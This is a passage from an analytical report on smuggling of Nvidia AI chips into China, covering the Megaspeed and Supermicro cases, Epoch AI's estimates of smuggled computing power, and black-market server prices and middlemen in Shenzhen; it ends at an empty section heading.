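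Megaspeed imported about 136,000 GPUs, but only some 86,000 were catalogued at its sites. The gap of about 50,000 chips, more than a third of the total, gave grounds for doubt. Those chips would amount to 50,000 H100 equivalents if they were all H100s or H200s, and about 115,000 if they were all B200s. That is between a twelfth and a fifth of Epoch AI's median estimate for all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

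Such a gap does not prove diversion. The missing servers may have been waiting for power, like many legally bought ones, or housed in other companies' buildings. Inspectors could check these explanations, and Megaspeed could settle much of the matter by showing them the missing machines switched on, with their serial numbers.

The scale of Megaspeed's dealings became clearer in December 2026. Reuters reviewed internal records of about $13.3 billion in deals during 2024 and 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). A Singapore unit of the Chinese technology company Alibaba appears often in the records, which show billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for Blackwell systems and computing capacity up to 2028. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the Alibaba unit's deposits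 at $3.6 billion and mentions an $804 million order for GB300 systems, which contain B300s, from a supplier linked to Inspur. Inspur is a Chinese server maker that the United States put on a trade blacklist in 2023.

The $13.3 billion includes loans, deposits and linked transactions, and may count some money more than once, so it does not measure chips bought or smuggled. The agreements with Alibaba may have been legal. The rules at the time allowed Alibaba's unit to rent computing power from servers that Megaspeed owned and ran abroad, but the seller would have needed a licence if the unit was to receive the servers.

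American officials suspected Megaspeed well before the public did. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024, according to the US Department of Commerce and US Department of Justice, and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company on site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead, and Commerce paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

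Supermicro had stopped dealing with Megaspeed about four months before Nvidia did. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee in early December 2026 that Nvidia acted because Megaspeed would not open some boxes. He also acknowledged a personal relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), which continued after the listing (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Nvidia was therefore checking an important customer whose head was close to Nvidia's own chief executive. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department had no evidence that Jensen Huang had broken the law.

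Singapore's police have found no offence so far but are still investigating, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Megaspeed says it does "legitimate and lawful business" and has systems to comply with American export rules. It has also announced an internal inquiry. The indictment of 8 December is the most direct link yet between the company and smuggling, but prosecutors have charged neither Megaspeed nor Alice Huang. The public allegations do not account for the 50,000 chips. Some of them may have been in the servers that Shao allegedly sent to China, or the chips and those servers may be largely unrelated.

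### How Nvidia's position changed

Prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers went to China within about three weeks in 2025. That same year, Jensen Huang said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, contrasts that remark with the later indictments. Huang's denial was hard to defend even at the time, since smaller cases were already public.

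By May 2026 Nvidia had told Gerut that its own checks had led to prosecutions and that diversion was "a recipe for failure", because the company gives no service or support for diverted systems. The lack of support must cause Chinese users some difficulty, especially with the newest racks, which are complicated to install and repair, but it does not seem to stop them. An investor told 财经杂志 that her group had equipped a data centre in Guizhou, in south-western China, with about 700 servers containing H200s, H100s and B300s. She said a large internet company was renting the whole data centre, which was running at full load.

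Huang testified under oath in December that diversion was difficult for Nvidia to control because it probably came from its "customer's customer's customer". He said Nvidia had found no evidence against Megaspeed in particular, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. The indictment followed within days. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government. It has also delayed its quarterly report to investors while it examines possible export control violations, according to The Straits Times.

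Huang's phrase partly fits the Supermicro case, because a chip designer cannot easily see where its chips go after several sales. Nvidia sold chips to Supermicro, which sold servers to the company in Southeast Asia, which allegedly passed them to buyers in China. But two of the people charged worked for Supermicro, Nvidia's immediate customer, and the Taiwanese prosecutors allege help from inside Nvidia itself. Megaspeed was also one of Nvidia's partners in the region. Nvidia could therefore have investigated at least part of the alleged wrongdoing in these cases without tracing chips through later resales.

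### Stored for later, or delivered at once?

Prosecutors in these cases describe prompt delivery to buyers who were already waiting, and have not accused anyone of storing chips to sell later at a higher price. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly discussed by encrypted message how many servers the Southeast Asian company should order and where in China each shipment should go. The warehouse was full of dummy servers because the real ones had already gone. In July 2025, according to Inquisitr, Liaw urged Shao to order 256 servers quickly to "catch up the early market share", which suggests Liaw expected to profit by being early.

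Some chips sit in warehouses on the way to buyers. A middleman told 财经杂志 that he visited three warehouses in Hong Kong on 3 September 2026 and counted at least four servers with B300s, eight with H100s and more than ten with H200s. His client chose four servers with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, and took two of them away immediately. About 25 Nvidia servers across three buildings, with customers walking through, look like a dealer's ordinary stock.

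The same traders do respond to rising prices. One seller in Shenzhen would sell a single B300 server only if the buyer also ordered eight more for later delivery. Others agreed a price in advance, then broke the contract when the servers arrived because the market price had risen by more than the penalty. They didn't need to keep a reserve to do this, since they waited only the few weeks between order and arrival and then sold the servers straight away to another buyer. Still, these cases show that sellers will break a deal for a better price, which a patient hoarder would also have to be willing to do.

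Megaspeed's unopened boxes are the closest example in these cases of a possible stockpile. They could have held working servers waiting for power or a buyer, dummy servers, or something unrelated. Public evidence does not show which. If the missing 50,000 chips were already running in China, they were not a stockpile in the scenario's sense.

The lack of a hoarding case is weaker evidence against hoarding than it may seem. An illegal export is complete once the goods reach China, so prosecutors have little reason to find out whether the buyer used the servers or stored them. Outside China, storing them may not be a crime. A company that bought servers openly in Malaysia before the November rule, told the seller the truth and kept them would have broken no export law. It would appear in a court case only if it later sent them somewhere illegally.

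## How many chips have been smuggled

No customs office counts smuggled AI chips, so every total is an estimate based on the smuggling that has been discovered. The most detailed estimate is in Epoch AI's study of April 2026. Its median for the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total computing power at the time. At the top of the interval, China would have got more computing power from smuggling than from legal imports and domestic production combined.

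These figures count chips once they enter China, whether or not anyone uses them, so they can't be used to work out how many sit unused. They exclude chips abroad that Chinese companies rent and chips that smugglers have bought but still keep in a third country.

Epoch AI estimated the total twice. A smuggled chip has to leave legal trade somewhere outside China and then pass to a user inside it, so a count of diverted chips and a count of resold chips should come out about the same. (If a Chinese company smuggles for itself through a shell company, Epoch AI treats the handover from the shell as the resale.)

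### The diversion side

Epoch AI began with twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and press investigations, and left out attempts that it knew had failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest involves a college student with six chips. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power: the Supermicro case, with about 80,000 chips (141,000 H100e), and Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips (111,000 H100e).

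Even this list involves some guesswork. Prosecutors valued the Supermicro servers in dollars, so Epoch AI had to assume a mix of chip models. It assumed that B200s made up half of the Supermicro chips and four-fifths of the Megaspeed chips. Its totals imply that a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, slightly more than the usual 2.3.

The list then needs two corrections, which pull in opposite directions. Some allegations are false or exaggerated, and some diverted chips never reached China. Epoch AI's median for the accuracy of the reports is 80%, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. On the other hand, most smuggling probably never becomes public, and Epoch AI's median for the share detected is about 25%. A simplified version of the calculation is:

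282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 900,000 H100e

Epoch AI's own median for the diversion side is much lower, at about 530,000 H100e (90% interval 180,000 to 1.6 million), mainly because it discounts the biggest cases individually before applying the general 80%. According to the March indictment, "most" of the servers in the Supermicro case went to China, so Epoch AI lets the value of the diverted servers range from $1.25 billion to the full $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, where the evidence was only a gap between two counts, it lets the number of diverted chips range from zero to 50,000.

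Using the middle of both ranges reduces Supermicro's total from 141,000 H100e to about 106,000 and Megaspeed's from 111,000 to about 56,000. Adding the 30,000 from the smaller cases brings the total to about 191,000, and 191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 is about 610,000. The rest of the gap presumably comes from doubts about the smaller cases and from how Epoch AI combined its inputs. It ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input and calculates a total, producing a range of results.

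The answer depends heavily on the detection rate:

| Share of smuggling detected | 282,000 H100e, less 20% | With the two largest cases also discounted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.3 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 900,000 | 610,000 |
| 60% | 376,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 282,000 | 191,000 |

### How good is the detection rate?

The detection rate is a judgement, because nobody has data on how much chip smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI used the detection rates it cites for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) as reference points. It considers these crimes closer to chip smuggling than the drug trade is, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments even if the authorities stopped none of them. That is a fair argument for a higher rate than customs officers achieve with drugs. But tax authorities can estimate what they usually miss by auditing some taxpayers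 at random, and nobody has done this with server buyers in Malaysia.

Epoch AI also gives two different upper bounds for the share of the trade that the authorities and the press have found. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a note gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The simulation probably used the note's version. Epoch AI describes several of its inputs with a lognormal distribution, whose median is the square root of the product of the two ends of such an interval. This formula gives 24.5% for the note's interval and about 28% for the main text's. The difference matters mostly at the low end of the results, because if 80% of the trade had been found, the total would be close to what is already public.

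There is reason to suspect that the true detection rate is above 25%. At that rate, every case as large as Supermicro's would imply about three times as much undetected smuggling, either in a few other giant schemes or in many small ones. Only a handful of manufacturers supply servers in large numbers, and investigators have been examining their customers closely, so several more schemes of that size would be hard to hide for long.

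Smuggling would be easier to miss if it consisted of many small shipments. IAPS's *AI chip smuggling into China*, an earlier report from a Washington policy institute, gave a separate estimate for smuggling in which a few cloud companies act as fronts and buy in bulk from Nvidia or server makers. These purchases leave invoices with large companies, while a traveller with six chips in a suitcase may leave no record. Epoch AI applies one detection rate to both kinds of smuggling, although the true rates must differ a good deal.

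Investigations are slow, so the detection rate for 2024 and 2025 is still rising. The Taiwanese indictment over B300 servers came in August 2026 and the arrest in the Earthmade case in October, both after Epoch AI had published its estimate. Adding these cases to the 660,000 would double-count any of their chips that reached China by the end of 2025, because the estimate already allows for undetected smuggling. If few large cases from 2024 and 2025 surface by, say, 2029, the detection rate was probably higher than Epoch AI assumed and the total closer to the bottom of its interval.

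### Do the two largest cases overlap?

Epoch AI treated the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases as separate because Megaspeed appeared to be a different firm from Company-1, the prosecutors' name for an unnamed Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case. Press reports also suggested that Megaspeed bought directly from Nvidia and from Aivres, another server maker. The indictment of 8 December 2026 connects the two cases by accusing the Supermicro defendants of diverting servers for Megaspeed and its customers. Epoch AI may therefore have counted some chips twice.

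A connection between the companies does not by itself mean that any chips were counted twice. A chip would be in both entries only if Company-1 bought it and it was also among the 136,000 in Megaspeed's import records. Servers that went straight from Company-1 to a Megaspeed customer in China would not be in those records. Company-1 also does not seem to be Megaspeed under another name. The Straits Times reports that Supermicro says it blocked Megaspeed from February 2025, but Company-1 was allegedly still sending its servers to China that April and May.

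The most likely overlap between the $2.5 billion and Megaspeed's recorded imports is the order for more than 1,000 servers that Liaw allegedly arranged for Megaspeed through a Japanese company. Epoch AI would have counted these servers twice only if both figures include them. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports that only some of them contained Blackwell chips, so a thousand of these servers would come to at most about 20,000 H100e, or 7% of Epoch AI's list.

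In the worst case, the Supermicro figure already includes all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Removing the Megaspeed entry would then lower the result of the simplified calculation from 610,000 to about 435,000. The combined median would fall less, to perhaps 560,000, because the resale side of the estimate does not use these cases.

The indictment also gives a reason to raise the estimate. Epoch AI had allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, which now looks less likely. If all 50,000 did and none were counted in the Supermicro figure, the simplified result would rise from 610,000 to about 790,000. Some double counting is possible, but it is not clear from the new allegations that 660,000 is too high.

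### The resale side

Epoch AI's estimate based on vendors inside China multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. It uses press reports from the summer of 2024, when the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 vendors for 2024. It widened the range to 20 to 200 for 2025 because fewer journalists had counted them.

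Sales per vendor are much harder to estimate, and Epoch AI used a 95% interval of 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The Financial Times reported that a single dealer sold almost $400 million worth of chips between April and July 2025, when the United States had banned the H20, so Epoch AI allowed for larger sellers in those months. Finally, it assumed that vendors and brokers handle about 82% of smuggled chips (90% interval 57% to 96%) and scaled up its estimate to include the rest.

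For 2024, the middle of the range for vendors is about 75, and a typical vendor sells about 1,600 chips a year. (Both are geometric midpoints, so 75 is about twice 38 and half of 150.) Multiplying them and dividing by 0.82 gives about 146,000 chips. But a few very large dealers raise the average well above what a typical vendor sells. If sales per vendor follow a lognormal distribution, the average is about 2,700 chips, and the same calculation gives 247,000. Epoch AI's simulation falls between these two approaches, since it lets vendors differ from one another but also have good and bad years together.

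The resale estimate for the two years has a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is high because the number of vendors and their sales are both very uncertain, and multiplying them compounds the uncertainty.

Counting vendors could make the estimate too high. Two shops can advertise the same chips, and some may have nothing to sell, since the reporters spoke to only 25 of the distributors in one investigation and 11 of the sellers in the other. The 82% figure could instead make the estimate too low. Epoch AI chose it partly because every diversion case known at the time involved a middleman, but a company that smuggles only for itself doesn't need to advertise and is the least likely to be caught.

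### Combining the two results

Epoch AI averaged the two sides and gave the diversion side more weight, because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is close to the higher of the two results, even though the average leans towards the lower one, because both distributions have long upper tails. In each round of the simulation, Epoch AI averaged one random draw from each side, and a very high draw on one side raises the average more than a very low draw can reduce it.

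Averaging the two estimates also narrows the interval. Its lower bound of 290,000 is higher than those of the separate estimates, 180,000 and 230,000. The narrower interval is justified if the errors in the two estimates are independent and so partly cancel out. Epoch AI seems to have assumed this, because averaging independent lognormal draws, weighted 60 to 40, gives almost exactly its published median and interval. But the errors are partly related, since five of the twelve diversion cases are also on the resale list and both estimates depend on similar guesses about which chips were in the servers. If one of the two estimates is right but we don't know which, the interval should be roughly 190,000 to 1.9 million.

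### Other estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first widely used estimate. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) bases its estimate on the long history of Chinese technology smuggling, the advantages of American chips over Chinese alternatives, and reports from six news outlets. Its median estimate is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but CNAS warns that the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied 10% of the AI training capacity China acquired that year.

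Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, projected the CNAS figure through 2025 and got a total of 452,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* measures H100e by 8-bit speed, as Epoch AI does, so their totals can be compared.

| Estimate | Period | Chips (median) | H100e (median) | 90% interval, H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
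| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk, with CNAS for 2024 | 2024–25 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

(The medians for the two years do not add up exactly to the median for both, again because of the long upper tails.)

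Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips represents nearly 50% more computing power than ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The numbers are similar only because Epoch AI's counts chips and ChinaTalk's measures computing power. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. A reader who took these for H100 equivalents would underestimate the computing power in Epoch AI's figure by about a third.

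Epoch AI's estimate differs from earlier ones more in the mix of chips than in their number. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that about 83% of smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% in the CNAS estimate, which included more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half were Blackwell chips. It estimated that the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their total computing power tripled.

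The similarity of the three estimates is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk built on CNAS's estimate, and Epoch AI took much of the resale side of its estimate from CNAS, including the method and several inputs. If CNAS's guess about sales per vendor was wrong, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

Erich Grunewald, who made the CNAS estimate with Tim Fist, has since estimated in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. This does not conflict with Epoch AI's figure of one-third, which leaves out chips rented abroad.

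### A check from customs data

Customs statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on guesses about detection rates or vendors. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a separate analysis by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have a reason to hide the destination from Malaysian officials but much less reason to hide the goods from Chinese officials, since the American controls are not Chinese law.

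At the prices Epoch AI used for the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. That is a little over a quarter of the 660,000, and all of it would have gone through one country. If most of the gap is smuggling, a total far below Epoch AI's interval is hard to believe. But two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, Chinese customs may list Malaysia as the origin of a server that was built there but sold through Singapore. The $3.2 billion also cannot be added to the alleged cases, because some of the same servers are probably in both.

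*Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report for the Washington research group C4ADS, combines Southeast Asian trade data with Chinese government and company records. The routes it traces include acquisition by Chinese universities. Such records could eventually improve the resale estimate, because they identify buyers directly and do not depend on which vendors advertise.

### What is known about 2026

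The CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates all stop at the end of 2025. The closest to a later estimate is SemiAnalysis's figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware in China. If all of it were eight-chip H100 servers drawing 10 kilowatts each, it would contain about 1.2 million chips. The number of H100e could be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts include cooling, or higher if much of the hardware is Blackwell, which does more computing per watt. Either way, it is probably above Epoch AI's median for the end of 2025 and roughly within its interval.

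Smuggling evidently continued into 2026. Kondi found in September that restricted chips were still reaching China, and dealers in Hong Kong were openly showing B300 servers that month. The pace is much less certain. Epoch AI expected smuggling to slow after several large operations were broken up, and licensed H200s could have replaced some smuggled chips, although Beijing let few in. The November rule on remote access may increase demand for smuggled chips again, but too late to affect the 2026 total much.

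If smugglers had matched their 2025 volume in 2026, they would have brought in another 480,000 H100e and raised the total to about 1.1 million by the end of the year. If sales had kept growing at their recent rate, the world's stock of AI computing power would have grown from 20 million to about 53 million H100e over the same year. The smuggled share would then have fallen from about 3.3% to 2.2%, even though the number of smuggled chips in China would have grown by more than half.

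## What banned chips sell for and how the trade works

In April 2026, dealers in Shenzhen, China, were asking 5.5 to 7 million yuan, or about $0.8 to $1 million, for a server with eight B300s. By late November they were asking around 20 million yuan, or $3 million. American buyers pay roughly $500,000 to $600,000 for the same machine. But nearly all the Chinese figures are quotes, and no published report confirms that a B300 server sold at any of these prices.

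### Prices in 2026

Traders quote a spot price for servers that the buyer can take away now, and a forward price, agreed today, for servers that will arrive weeks later.

| Date in 2026 | Yuan per server | Dollars | Type of figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | 5.5–7 million | $0.8–1.0 million | Spot quotes |
| Early August | 9.06 million | $1.35 million | Forward quote, 8–12 weeks |
| 8 September | 10.3 million | $1.5 million | Forward contract, 4–8 weeks |
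| September | Over 15 million | Over $2.2 million | Spot quotes |
| 10 October | Over 17 million | Over $2.5 million | Spot quotes |
| Early November | About 19 million | $2.8 million | Reported black-market price |
| Late November | About 20 million | $3 million | Spot quotes |

The prices up to October come from 财经杂志, and the early November price comes from Downing. The last price is from the South China Morning Post, as relayed by 方 (2026) in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) gives an even higher top asking price of $3.4 million, five to six times the server's US price.

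The best documented price is the 10.3 million yuan of 8 September, which appears in a purchase contract that a trader sent to 财经杂志. The contract records the agreed price, but the buyer may never have paid it or received the server. Quotes are weaker evidence because a dealer may start high and expect to haggle, several middlemen may each add a margin to the same machine, and some of the people quoting prices have nothing to sell. Reporters also could not authenticate the servers on offer. The upward trend is more credible than any single figure because several outlets reported it over several months.

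American rents show how high these prices are. A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States in late November, so an eight-chip server could earn at most about $504,000 a year (7.19 × 8 × 8,760 hours), before electricity and other costs. At that rate, an American buyer recovers the purchase price in a little over a year, while someone who paid $3 million would need almost six years, by which time the chips would be badly outdated. If many buyers really pay $3 million, either rents inside China must be several times higher or the buyers must badly want their own hardware.

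Older chips also rose in price. By June, the price of five-year-old A100 servers had tripled to as much as $82,000 after a smuggling crackdown and a customs freeze, according to James (2026), *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. Buyers were also converting gaming cards for AI work. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so an $82,000 server provided about 2.5 H100e, at $33,000 each. At April's prices, a B300 server cost $45,000 to $57,000 per H100e, which helps explain why buyers wanted such old machines.

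Even after its price tripled, the A100 was not a good long-term investment. Nvidia launched its own eight-chip A100 server in 2020 at $199,000, so an early buyer who sold at the top price in June 2026 still lost more than half of the purchase price, not counting what the server had earned in use. The people who did well had bought second-hand shortly before the crackdown.

### Owners and middlemen

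For its October investigation, 财经杂志 followed Zhou Zijie, a professional middleman who spent two months asking around for restricted Nvidia chips and did not complete a deal. Ferreira, by contrast, writes that finding them in Shenzhen is "simply a matter of asking the right person".

Zhou flew to Shenzhen in August, when some traders were claiming that the city had 1,000 B300 servers ready for sale. On his third day he heard that the servers' owners were staying at a hotel. He found forty or fifty people in the lobby and on the street outside, and all of them were middlemen like him. Many were new to the business and had previously run restaurants or beauty salons, sold gold or mined bitcoin. Zhou's financial backer was also a middleman, though a better connected one. The two had discussed a fee for Zhou of about 33,500 yuan per server, roughly 0.2% of the September spot price.

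With so many people looking for the same few machines, the supply can seem much larger than it is. One real server may appear in dozens of chat groups, each time posted by a different person.

Owners put up with the middlemen because dealing directly with buyers is dangerous, and each extra middleman gives them more protection. Zhang Yilin, another middleman, explained that an owner cannot easily tell a real customer from a competitor or someone who is just curious, and that any of them might report the owner to the authorities.

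Sellers try to screen out time-wasters by asking for a business licence and bank records before they discuss a sale. One of Zhou's prospective customers sent a faked bank statement. Another, who claimed to represent a local fire-safety association, stopped replying when Zhou asked for proof of funds. Large companies that do have the money often refuse to provide documents because middlemen have made them false promises before, so genuine buyers and sellers in Shenzhen can fail to meet.

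Payment is difficult too. In September, a Shenzhen company represented by the middleman Zhang chose four AMD servers in Hong Kong. US rules also restrict these servers. The company was to pay Zhang's friends in yuan, and they would pay the servers' owner in dollars. First the two sides argued over who should pay China's 13% value-added tax. Then the bank transfer to the owner failed. A Chinese trading company eventually took over the payment, customs and transport in return for a cut, and Zhang earned nothing.

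The argument over tax suggests that these servers were going to pass through Chinese customs as ordinary imports. Zhou also looked for owners among companies that imported openly. He searched public customs and tax records for trading companies that had declared technology products and suddenly paid large tax bills. But the trade still carries legal risk inside China. 财经杂志 warns that people who help bring in smuggled servers, including those who only handle the money or transport, could be treated as accomplices.

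Buyers who pay in advance can lose the whole payment. Zhang showed the magazine a Hong Kong police report about an order for memory chips worth more than 8 million yuan. After the money arrived, another middleman in the deal moved it out of the Hong Kong account and left for a different country. The customer bore the loss because it had authorised the transfer.

Most of the trade probably bypasses people like Zhou and Zhang. Li Ling, who works for a company that buys servers for Chinese clients through Nvidia's distributors, told 财经杂志 that such orders start at 128 servers. At the September forward price, an order that size costs about 1.3 billion yuan, or nearly $200 million. The servers first have to be switched on in a third country, presumably to satisfy the supplier, and then go to the mainland through Hong Kong or a similar place.

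财经杂志 reports that transit companies abroad make the large profits. A server that cost $550,000 at the factory sold forward for $1.35 million in early August. The $800,000 difference had to cover transport, tax, payments to people along the route and the cost of any servers the authorities seized, and it is unclear how much was left as profit.

GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent Chinese repair shops that salvage components from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs and modify them by hand. Owners of smuggled chips can therefore get some repairs without Nvidia's help, and old chips stay in use longer.

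### Why sellers break forward contracts

Forward contracts are common because few sellers have a server on hand, but they are unreliable when prices rise quickly. Zhou gave 财经杂志 the example of an owner who sells a server forward for 7 million yuan and sees the spot price reach 13 million by the time it arrives. If the owner breaks the contract, they refund whatever the buyer has paid, pay a 30% penalty of 2.1 million, and sell the server to somebody else for 13 million. That leaves 10.9 million, which is 3.9 million more than they would have received by delivering.

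If the forward price is *F* and the penalty is a share *p* of it, the seller earns more by breaking the contract once the spot price exceeds *F* × (1 + *p*). In Zhou's example, that threshold is 9.1 million yuan.

The contract of 8 September shows how weak these penalties can be. It set a penalty of 5% for late delivery, and 30% plus a refund with interest if the seller passed the goods on to another buyer. Delivery was due between early October and early November, when the spot price was above 17 million yuan. A seller who delivered would have received 10.3 million yuan, while one who sold the server elsewhere and paid the 30% would have kept about 13.9 million, less the interest. The penalty would have needed to be around 65% to make delivery the better choice. A seller who passed off the resale as a delay might have owed only 5%.

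Even these penalties may be hard to collect, since courts may not protect a contract for irregularly imported goods. The seller can try to hold the buyer to the contract if the price falls, but can pay the penalty or disappear if it rises. The authorities may also seize the server before it reaches the buyer. These risks are probably much of the reason the September forward price was about a third below the spot price.

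Zhou said that all the B300s on the spot market came from broken contracts. That is surely an exaggeration, but it may be true of many of them.

Zhou came closest to a B300 in a warehouse near the Futian border crossing, where visitors had to leave their phones outside. The seller insisted on an order for eight more and refused Zhou's repeated requests for just one. At around 10 million yuan each, the eight forward orders would have committed the buyer to about 80 million yuan more.

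This owner was holding back a server to attract a bigger deal. Someone hoarding chips until the price rose would not normally agree in advance on a price for eight more, unless they wanted the deposits and planned to break the contracts if prices rose. A buyer could not have known whether this owner planned to do that.

### What the November rule did to prices

Nvidia's cloud partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese business even before the US government restricted remote access in November, according to Downing. By early December, B300 rents inside China had risen nearly 10% since mid-November, 方 reported. In the United States, they had fallen about 7%, from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19.

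*US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) summarises CNBC reporting that sellers were offering an unusually large number of Nvidia chips, including thousands of B300s. Jack Duhamel, president of the AI hardware marketplace GPU Mart, said the surge was a direct result of the rule, which one seller had given as the reason for selling. Two other people said the chips had been intended for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Asian data centres were also trying to rent their spare capacity to American customers.

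The rule changed who may use the chips but not how many there are, so it could produce a shortage in one place and a surplus in another. For example, a data centre in Malaysia might rent 1,000 B300s to an AI company in Shenzhen. If the data centre cannot get a licence, it loses that tenant, and the company needs 1,000 other chips. The company looks for them inside China, where supply cannot grow quickly, so rents there go up. The data centre looks for customers it is still allowed to serve, many of them American, and rents in Malaysia go down.

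The effect so far is modest and only a few weeks old. Some of the fall in American rents may have happened before the rule, since the higher figure is from October. The effect may also grow, because data centres that already had Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

Not every kind of chip became more expensive in China. On 3 December, 钛媒体's *一张显卡两周跌4000块，算力租赁的“房东”们被套住了* reported that the price of one graphics card had fallen by 4,000 yuan (about $600) in two weeks, which hurt owners who had bought cards to rent out. The card was presumably much cheaper than a B300, since a fall that small would hardly be noticeable on a B300. The shortage seems to be worst for the most powerful chips.

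The surplus gives smugglers a supply and a motive. A server that costs $550,000 outside China and sells for $3 million in Shenzhen leaves $2.45 million to cover other costs and risk. If the "thousands" of B300s are 4,000 chips, they would fill 500 servers, and selling them all in China at that price would bring in over $1.2 billion more than they cost. But this would do little to end the shortage, because the chips amount to about 9,000 H100e, less than 2% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all the AI computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

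The buyers of these chips are unknown. American companies could easily buy all of them, since Nvidia still describes demand as far above supply. According to Stan, Nvidia has stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, so smugglers who lose this batch may struggle to get another by the usual route.

### Who buys

The largest buyers seem to be Chinese technology companies. In June, 雷峰网's *存储巨头上市估值冲万亿* reported that big firms were buying B300s by the thousand under their own names. The Chinese wording suggests that these were servers, and even 2,000 servers would contain 16,000 chips. In August, 雷峰网 reported that one large company in eastern China was making its suppliers choose between it and other buyers. Arrangements like this leave fewer chips for smaller customers, who then have to depend on middlemen.

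Smaller investors buy servers to rent them out. Lin Qian, the investor whose group equipped the data centre in Guizhou, told 财经杂志 that the greatest regret of her life was not buying more Nvidia servers while they were cheap. Now she has to beg for a few. Her group could have made a lot of money by storing servers from 2025 and selling them in late 2026, but it had already put the ones it bought into use.

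Some customers are outside China. A vendor in Shenzhen told the Washington Post that Russians and Iranians also bought Nvidia chips from him, according to Stan. Another Chinese reseller offered Russian buyers B300 servers stored in Malaysia and said they were ready to ship, according to *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026). The November rule had unsettled this reseller, understandably, since Malaysia is now one of the countries with a new licence requirement.

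Both accounts rely on what sellers said about their own business, and sellers like to make demand look strong. Neither shows how many chips went to Russia or Iran, or what anyone there used them for. But they suggest that Chinese traders supply other countries under US restrictions as well as China. A stock of chips held by such a trader could therefore reach several kinds of excluded buyer.

The richest Chinese customers may not keep paying these prices. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to shift their 2027 hardware budgets towards Chinese chips, according to a Reuters report that 方 cites. President Trump has said that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once a newer generation is available.

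### Are sellers holding chips back?

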